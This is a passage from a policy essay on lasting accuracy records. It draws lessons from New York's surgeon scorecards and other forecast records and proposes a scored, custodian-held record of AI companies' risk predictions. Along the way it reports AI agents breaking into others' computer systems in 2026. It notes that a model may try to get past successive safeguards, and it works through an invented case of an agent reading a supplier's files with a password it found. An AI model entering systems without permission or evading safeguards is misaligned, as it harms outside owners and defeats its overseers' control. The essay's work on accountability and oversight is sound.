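The state could require hospitals to submit the data because they need its permission to offer heart surgery. Hospitals code the patients, and the state does the scoring. The state was reluctant to name individual surgeons, but Newsday sued for their results and won in 1991, and the state has published them ever since.

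Edward Hannan, who helped the state design the system, and his colleagues reported in 1994 that the death rate, adjusted for patients' condition, fell by 41% between 1989 and 1992, from 4.17% to 2.45%. The unadjusted rate fell by 21%, from 3.52% to 2.78%. The adjusted rate fell further because hospitals reported sicker patients, but not all of the reported increase in illness was real. Jesse Green and Neil Wintfeld found in 1995 that the share of patients recorded as having kidney failure had risen from 0.4% to 2.8% in about two years. A hospital that records more illness raises its expected deaths even if its care doesn't change. The department audits samples of the records, which limits such exaggeration.

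Comparisons with other states give mixed results. Eric Peterson and colleagues found that among Medicare patients, deaths after bypass surgery fell by 33% in New York between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19% nationally. They found no sign that more New Yorkers had to leave the state for surgery. But deaths also fell steeply in Massachusetts, which had no public reports at the time.

The most serious charge is that surgeons protected their scores by turning away patients who might die. In a survey published in 1999, 62% of New York's heart surgeons said they had refused at least one high-risk bypass patient in the previous year, mainly because of the reports. Their fear makes sense if the model underestimates the risk for such patients. Suppose a surgeon has had four deaths, the same number the model predicts, and then accepts ten more patients who each have a 20% chance of dying. If the model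 puts their risk at only 10%, it predicts one more death, but on average two occur. The surgeon now has six deaths against a predicted five and looks 20% worse than average. If each of those ten patients would have had a 30% chance of dying without surgery, refusing them all leads to one more death on average than operating, and no surgeon's record includes it.

A study of surgical patients alone can't detect this harm. In 2003 the economist David Dranove and colleagues looked at all older heart attack patients, whether or not they had surgery, in New York and Pennsylvania, which had similar reports. They found that surgeons had shifted towards healthier patients and that sicker patients fared worse, at least in the first few years. This is better evidence of the reports' overall effect than the falling death rate, though it covers only two states and a short period. The reports probably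 made surgery safer for those who had it, and probably also kept some people from having it. In response, New York has since 2006 left out of its measure some of the most desperate cases, patients whose hearts were already failing to keep them alive, so that surgeons have less reason to refuse them.

### What the lasting records share with the failed ones

| Record | How often outcomes arrive | Owner | Legal duty | Regular users | Who scores |
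|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane forecasts | Every six hours during a storm | Federal weather service | Report on official targets | Millions of residents, and the officials who order evacuations | The forecasters, with outside checks |
| Budget forecasts | Yearly | Independent public body | Publish an accuracy report each year | The Treasury, Parliament and investors | The forecasters |
| Earthquake forecasts | About weekly in California | Research network | None | Some hundreds of scientists and a few agencies | A testing centre |
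| Nuclear precursors | A few precursors a year, almost no core damage | Federal regulator | Operators must report events | The regulator and some dozens of plants | Nobody scores the probabilities |
| Heart surgery | Thousands of operations a year | State health department | Hospitals must send data | About 40 hospitals, their surgeons and some patients | The state |

Several features of the lasting records in this table were also present in records that failed. The intelligence agencies' prediction market and Google's market on its quarterly goals both had frequent outcomes, but neither lasted. Separating the scorer from the forecaster didn't protect the stock analysts' recommendations, which a separate company stored and altered, while the hurricane and budget forecasters have scored themselves for years. Separation makes a record easier to believe, but it doesn't seem to determine whether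 the record lasts.

A permanent owner helps more, but it isn't always enough. The prediction market lapsed when no agency would take it on, and CSEP's daily forecasts depended on a testing centre that needed maintaining. Yet the Medicare agency, a permanent owner, dropped its hospital death rates within seven years. New York faced the same complaint of unfairness, but it had better data, and its power to license heart surgery made it hard for hospitals to withdraw. Medicare and New York are the closest these cases come to a controlled comparison, and they suggest that a record survives criticism more easily if its owner can fix what the critics complain about.

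No law required anyone to publish an accuracy report for any of the failed records. That is their clearest difference from the OBR, though CSEP had no such law either, and the hurricane reports began without one. A new majority can also repeal a law. The act that created the OBR repealed a Fiscal Responsibility Act that Parliament had passed just the year before.

How people use an accuracy record seems to matter more than how many people use it. The Medicare lists had plenty of readers, but hospitals could run without them. Officials on a threatened coast need a hurricane forecast, and when they must decide whether to evacuate a city, they want to know how far off the forecast usually is. The Center would have to keep forecasting even after a terrible season, so it would gain little by dropping the scores. NASA, by contrast, could fly to the Moon without calculating the odds. But intelligence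 agencies must also produce estimates every day, and for decades they didn't score them. Their readers had never seen an error figure and did not ask for one.

These are well-known cases, not a random sample, so they can't show how much any one feature raises the chances of survival. Records that lapsed quietly after a year or two are the least likely to be documented, and some of them may well have had a law, an owner and frequent outcomes too.

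### What carries over to AI

AI forecasters could adopt several of these practices unchanged. They could compare every forecast with a simple baseline, such as assuming that a recent trend continues, and keep the original forecast on record after issuing a correction. An outside body could hold a company's forecasting method and run it on each new model, as CSEP did with earthquake forecasting code. Regulators could require companies to report near misses by a fixed deadline, as the nuclear industry has had to do for decades.

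The nuclear calculation is harder to apply to AI. The NRC can multiply the failure rates of pumps and generators because this equipment has failed often enough to measure those rates, and because the failures aren't deliberate. Nobody has comparable figures for the safeguards around an AI model. A model that is trying to get past one safeguard may also try to get past the next, so multiplying the probabilities as if the failures were independent could greatly understate the danger.

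Past accuracy is also a weaker guide to future accuracy in a field that changes quickly. The earthquake researchers left the main settings of their models unchanged for up to 11 years, and most of the models still gave reasonable counts at the end. METR's early trend for AI time horizons was far too low within two years.

A company that expects a published score might decline the hardest outside tests, much as surgeons in New York declined the sickest patients, which would make its record look better. An outsider would need to know which tests the company had turned down to detect this.

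The greatest difference is in how quickly and clearly outcomes become known. A hurricane forecaster learns within five days how many miles the forecast missed by, and hardly anyone disputes the answer. In 2025 the Center issued 538 forecasts for the Atlantic and eastern Pacific. A company that released four major models a year and made five predictions about each would need 27 years to make as many. Successive forecasts of one storm overlap, so the Center's real advantage is smaller, but still large. AI companies can check predictions about test results that quickly, but not predictions about catastrophes. People may disagree about how serious even a past near miss was, as they did over the break-ins by Claude Mythos 5, and they have no equivalent of satellite images to settle the question.

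## How to build a record of AI risk predictions that lasts

To make predictions easier to settle, AI companies need to agree beforehand on the criteria for judging them and who will judge. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone can clearly verify or falsify. She worries that plans for outside auditors are further along than the claims they would audit.

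A scored record could supply such claims. The company, forecast, incident and scores in the following example are invented.

### One invented forecast, from question to score

The company has to choose its questions before anyone knows which answers will embarrass it, using a procedure that doesn't depend on what its forecasters think of. It therefore asks the same four questions every quarter about each of four risks: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research. Will a named precursor event happen? Will the next model pass a set score on a named test? Will the safeguard withstand outside attack for a fixed period? Will the safeguard be running everywhere it should? Outsiders suggest more questions, and the custodian picks four of them at random, bringing the total to 20.

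Twenty questions can expose a large error fairly quickly. If the company gives every event a 10% chance when the true chance is 30%, about six will happen in a quarter instead of two. If 10% were right, six or more would happen only about 1% of the time. That figure assumes the events are independent. Events in several questions about one model are not, so the error might take a few quarters to show.

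One question on loss of control concerns a break-in like those Anthropic disclosed in 2026.

| Field | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Event | An AI agent run by the company gets into a computer system that belongs to someone else, without the owner's permission |
| Period | 1 April to 30 June 2027 |
| Probability | 15% if the company connects any test environment to the live internet during the period, 8% if it doesn't |
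| What counts | Logs show that the agent ran commands or read files behind a login, and the owner confirms that it had given no permission |
| What doesn't count | Reading public pages, or entering systems hired for the test |
| Baseline | 30% |
| Decision | If the probability that applies is 10% or more, a person checks the agents' outside connections every day |
| Deposited | 25 March 2027 |

The two probabilities cover both possibilities, so one of them will always get a score. The baseline comes from a rule that needs no judgment, which adds one to the number of past events and two to the number of quarters. The event happened in two of the previous eight quarters, so the baseline is 3/10. Without the additions, a company with no past incidents would have a baseline of zero. The record includes the decision because people are more likely to maintain a record they use. The forecasters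 know about the daily checks, so their 15% already accounts for them.

Before depositing the entry, the company asks two outsiders to apply it to made-up cases, such as an agent that logs in with a password it found on a public web page. If the outsiders disagree, the company rewords the entry. This takes about an hour.

The company then sends the entry to two custodians, because one custodian can lose or alter a file, as Thomson Financial did with its stock recommendations. Each custodian gives the entry a number and publishes a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone alters a single character. The company adds a long random number to the text first, because otherwise anyone who guessed the wording could compute the fingerprint for each whole percentage from 0 to 100 until one matched. Without the custodians' numbering, a company could deposit ten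 contradictory forecasts and later reveal only the best one.

In May the company connects a test environment to the internet, so the 15% applies. On 9 June an agent finds a password in a public code library and reads files on a supplier's server. The company's staff argue that the supplier would have given permission if asked. Three people who made no forecast, and who don't work for anyone who did, decide the question. Two vote yes because the entry's criterion is whether the supplier had given permission, and it hadn't. The third votes no, and the record includes the dissent. The result stays provisional for a year, since a company can discover a break-in months later, as Anthropic did.

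The company's Brier score is (1 − 0.15)², or 0.72, where lower is better. The baseline's is (1 − 0.30)², or 0.49, so the company did worse than a rule that requires no judgment. One event is weak evidence of anyone's skill, but the score still goes into the average with the other 19.

The custodians publish the results on 15 September. The company set this date before the quarter began, so nobody can delay publication until a better quarter. For the next quarter, the forecasters raise their 15% estimate to 35% and explain in writing that they had wrongly assumed agents would stop at a login page. The record labels every change as new evidence, a changed definition or the correction of a mistake. When Anthropic planned changes to its February risk report, METR set a useful precedent by keeping both its original review and its updated one, with an appendix listing the differences.

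### Judging results or methods

Regulators mostly check how a company reached its judgment, which is process accountability. The example above relies on outcome accountability. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, describe how each can go wrong. People judged on their method may produce paperwork that looks rigorous and focus on impressing their superiors, while people judged on results may manipulate the results. For example, division managers at the food company Heinz earned bonuses only if profits rose each year, so they shifted the timing of shipments and prepaid for services.

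The Good Judgment Project compared the two approaches in the fourth year of IARPA's forecasting tournament. For almost ten months from August 2014, 1,850 people could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile. In the main experiment, the researchers gave everyone the same training, then randomly assigned them to be judged on accuracy, on method or on an equal mix of the two. Half of the method score came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often. The other half came from other forecasters' ratings of the reasons people wrote for their forecasts.

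| Judged on | Brier score of the group's average forecast (lower is better) | How often a written reason led a reader to change a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.14 | 8.2% |
| Equal mix | 0.15 | 9.9% |
| Method | 0.165 | 10.6% |

(The researchers used Brier's original scale, so the scores here are half of theirs.)

The accuracy group's lead grew during the year, which suggests that its members were learning from results. The gap between individuals was much smaller, about 0.009 on the same scale. People judged on method wrote more persuasive reasons, but readers who changed their forecasts in response became no more accurate than readers of the other groups' reasons. The researchers tried only one version of each system, and different method rules might have worked better.

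These forecasters learned a result about three times a month. Nobody gets feedback that often on forecasts of catastrophe, so the experiment supports accuracy scoring only where results arrive within a year or so. For a longer forecast, such as the chance of an AI-assisted epidemic by 2035, a reviewer can judge only the forecasters' method (which evidence they used and whether they considered other explanations) and their record on shorter-term questions. The mixed group did nearly as well as the accuracy group, so judging forecasters on both method and accuracy need not make their forecasts much less accurate.

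### What to publish, and when

Publishing a forecast immediately gives outsiders the most to check, and this works well for most questions about test results. But publishing a forecast that a named filter has a 40% chance of failing within a week could help attackers choose a target.

For such cases, the custodians can publish the fingerprint immediately and the text a year later. The company then has time to repair the filter, and the fingerprint proves that nobody has rewritten the forecast. Delayed publication also reveals when a company sounds surer in public than in private. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated from the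 private version that one indicator implied 1.97. Outsiders learned of the difference because METR had read both versions. With delayed publication, they would learn of it on a known date, even if no reviewer had access to the private version.

Publishing only totals protects secrets best but hides the most. Suppose the company gives 2% to each of 18 unlikely events, none of which happens, and 20% to each of two serious break-ins, both of which do. Its average Brier score is 0.064, which looks much better than the 0.25 it would get by guessing 50% every time. The custodians would have to calculate the totals and include the baseline's score and a count of events at each level of probability. Even then, readers would not learn which risk the company had misjudged. Totals make sense only for forecasts that would still be dangerous to publish after a year, such as one about a particular route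 to a biological weapon.

### Legal protection and its abuses

A company's lawyers may object to writing down "15%" because the supplier in the example could quote it in court. Aviation and medicine have faced the same problem.

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning hadn't reached other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots to report such near misses, and in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports, because pilots were unlikely to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA removes names from the reports. A pilot who reports breaking a rule within ten days can avoid a penalty, unless the violation was deliberate or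 criminal, it caused an accident, or the FAA has found another violation by the pilot in the previous five years.

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 gives American hospitals a broader protection. When a hospital sends an analysis of its mistakes to a specialist safety organisation, patients who sue generally can't obtain that analysis, though they can still get the original medical records. Some hospitals also claimed the protection for incident reports that state law required them to keep. In 2017 Florida's Supreme Court rejected one such claim, which would have let a hospital hide records from patients by filing them in the protected system.

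Accident investigation offers a more suitable model for forecasts. US law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of a crash out of lawsuits for damages, but lets courts use its investigators' factual reports. A similar law for AI would protect a forecast's probability, its score and a short written reason, while courts could still use logs, test results, budgets and emails. The supplier could then prove that the agent entered its server and that the company had skipped a safeguard, but couldn't quote the 15% forecast.

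That protection sometimes removes the best evidence that a company knew of a danger. If the company had put the chance of a break-in at 60% and done nothing, the supplier ought to be able to say so. A judge could therefore read the forecast in private and release it if the company appears to have knowingly ignored a danger. The 2005 act already allows something like this in criminal cases. The company should also lose the protection if it deposits a forecast late, lies in it or keeps it from the regulator.

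All of this needs legislation, so a company that starts now takes the legal risk itself. It could begin with forecasts about its own simulated tests, where there is no outside victim who could sue.

### Outside assessors as custodians

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices. These evaluators could check predictions against internal logs, which hardly anyone else can see. Whether they should also store the predictions depends on what rights the evaluators have.

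| Assessor | Access | Period |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access | Ongoing |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff, studying whether models try to subvert their own alignment or controls | Four months |
| Transluce at OpenAI | On-site review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks |
| METR and Goodfire at OpenAI | Work within an agreed scope | Pilot |

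METR has the broadest access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says METR will publish its own risk assessments, and that evaluators shouldn't depend financially on a company they assess or hold equity in it. However, Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports.

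The four assessors named in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The projects are also limited in scope. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of tests for faults such as deception and manipulation. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research says its right to explain the limits of its work publicly is an essential part of the deal. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the pilot fell short of the promise but praised the choice of assessors.

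Stronger rights have not always meant more disclosure. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review, but Anthropic removed nothing. For the following month's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had the right to tell readers about the redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was protecting information that could speed up competitors. The earlier review had relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report, whereas the later one drew on much more private data, so there was more to remove.

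A source in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) said that the information labs want to protect can overlap with what an evaluator needs to explain a risk. Forecasts avoid much of this problem, because knowing that an event was given a 15% chance and then happened doesn't help a competitor train a model. But a forecast of when the next model will pass a threshold reveals something about a company's plans, so it may need the one-year delay.

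Independence is harder to secure than access. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no. Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, and METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges notes that accountants with comparable ties would have to step aside. METR has still disagreed with Anthropic in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low but said the models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold. If Anthropic had predicted that the models wouldn't cross it, Anthropic would have marked the prediction right and METR might not have.

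The work is best split between the embedded assessor and an outside archive. The assessor helps decide whether forecasts came true, because it can read the logs. A university library or public archive, which needs nothing from the company, stores the forecasts. If the company ends the assessor's access after a bad quarter, the company can't withdraw the forecasts, and the archive still publishes them on the set date.

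### How much AI could do

The full record would take about 1,100 hours of work a year if each of its 80 forecasts needed three hours to word, an hour from each of five forecasters and two hours from each of three people deciding the outcome. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's assessment at Anthropic occupied the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, which is about the same amount of work. A large AI company can easily spare that much staff time, but a small research group can't.

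Language models could do much of this work. They can draft questions and apply them to dozens of made-up cases, which would reveal ambiguous wording faster than two outsiders could. They can also forecast every question, which would supply a second baseline. Simulated panels of experts were about as good as Open Philanthropy's staff at telling likely events from unlikely ones, though on different questions. A model must make its forecast before the period begins, because a later forecast could draw on the result. The simple baseline should stay as well, since newer models will forecast better and a company could appear to get worse only because the comparison had improved.

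Deciding outcomes takes the most time in this estimate, at 480 hours. Suppose two models from different developers each decide 95% of the 80 questions correctly, and their errors are independent. They would disagree on about eight questions a year and make the same mistake about once in five years. People could settle the eight disagreements and check a random tenth of the rest, which would cut the 480 hours to about 90. But the errors probably wouldn't be independent, because a badly worded question could lead both models to the same wrong answer. The random checks would give some idea of how often that happens.

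No model should decide a question about its own behaviour or that of another model from the same company. Anthropic had to withdraw its first explanation of the break-ins partly because the explanation relied on Claude's statements about its own beliefs. People should decide all the questions on loss of control, which make up at least a fifth of the total in this design.

### How a company could cheat

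Tetlock and Mellers expected managers to raise their accuracy scores by making more easy predictions or by reclassifying errors as "almost right". The fixed questions limit how many easy predictions a company can add, and the baseline removes most of the benefit of making them. If nothing like the event has ever happened, the baseline will also be low, so the company gains little by saying 1%. Having other people decide the outcomes deals with the reclassified errors.

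A company could also avoid being scored by attaching a condition that will never hold to its forecast. Giving a second probability for when the condition fails prevents this. But the company may still control whether the condition holds. In the example, it could disconnect its test environments to improve its score if it trusted the 8% more than the 15%, though this would also make a break-in less likely.

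The custodians should penalize the company for skipping a question by entering a forecast of 50% for it. If an event has a 10% chance of happening, an honest forecast of 10% has an expected Brier score of 0.09, while the 50% entry scores 0.25, which is worse. Skipping makes sense only when the company has no idea of the answer, and then 50% fairly describes its view. The record should also list any outside tests the company has declined.

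An assessor can avoid finding incidents by not looking for them. Checking transcripts at random doesn't help much when incidents are rare. If ten transcripts in a million contain a break-in, a random sample of 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of including any of them. The assessor should instead search every transcript in which an agent contacted an outside system, and state in the record how many were searched.

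The daily checks also give people a reason to shade their forecasts. A manager who wants to avoid the checks might press for 9% instead of 15%. A worried engineer might push the figure up to ensure the checks happen, which is close to what Tetlock and Mellers call the "I-made-the-right-mistake" defence. To limit this, each forecaster can submit a figure privately before seeing the others, and the company can use the median. If people still shade their forecasts, events with forecasts just below 10% will happen more or less often than predicted, but it may take years to notice.

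A company may also withdraw after a bad year because it honestly believes its forecasts are worthless, even though good forecasters have bad years too. Suppose all 80 events have a true chance of 10%, the company says 10% and the baseline says 15%. The company's forecasts are exactly right, but they will still score worse than the baseline in about one year in six. Over three years, that chance falls to about one in twelve. The company should therefore commit to at least three years, pay the custodians in advance and write down the conditions for dropping a question. Colorado State had 20 years of scores when it dropped its December hurricane forecast. If the company stops early, the custodians publish everything it has deposited and the reason it gives.

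These rules can't require a company to join, which only a law could do. Companies that expect the worst results have the most reason to stay out, as the disclosure models predict.

### Versions for a company, a regulator and a small group

| | AI company | Regulator | Small research group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 20 a quarter | Forecasts that companies already submit, plus a few of its own | Five a quarter, on public events and published tests |
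| Who stores them | Two outside archives | A national archive or audit office | A public archive |
| Who decides | An embedded assessor and two other outsiders | An audit office | Another research group, in exchange for the same help |
| When results appear | Quarterly, or after a year if sensitive | Yearly, at first without company names | Quarterly |
| What it can start alone | Deposit predictions for its next model before testing it | Compare old forecasts with later reports in its files | Publish five dated forecasts |

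The company's first step takes very little work, because its staff already have some idea of how the next model will do and have already scheduled the tests. They could write down 20 probabilities in an afternoon, deposit them, and print them beside the results in the next system card. But the company should make one person responsible for the record and give that person a budget. Otherwise the record may lapse because nobody owns it, as the intelligence agencies' prediction market did.

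A regulator can begin with information companies have already provided. The EU's AI Office could take the dates companies gave for reaching the next level of danger and mark which dates have passed. It should let each company correct factual mistakes in its own results before the office publishes the totals. Leaving out names for the first year or two would help keep companies cooperative, though there are so few companies that readers may guess which is which. The regulator should also make forecasts of its own, such as how many serious incidents companies will report next year, because companies will more easily accept a scoring rule that the regulator applies to itself.

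The small group has the least to lose and can publish everything at once. Its main problem is that it would collect results slowly. At five questions a quarter, it would need four years to collect as many as the company gets in one. Several groups could answer the same questions, which would let them share the work of writing questions and judging outcomes, and would make their scores comparable. A funder could pay for the judging separately, so that it doesn't stop when a researcher's grant ends.
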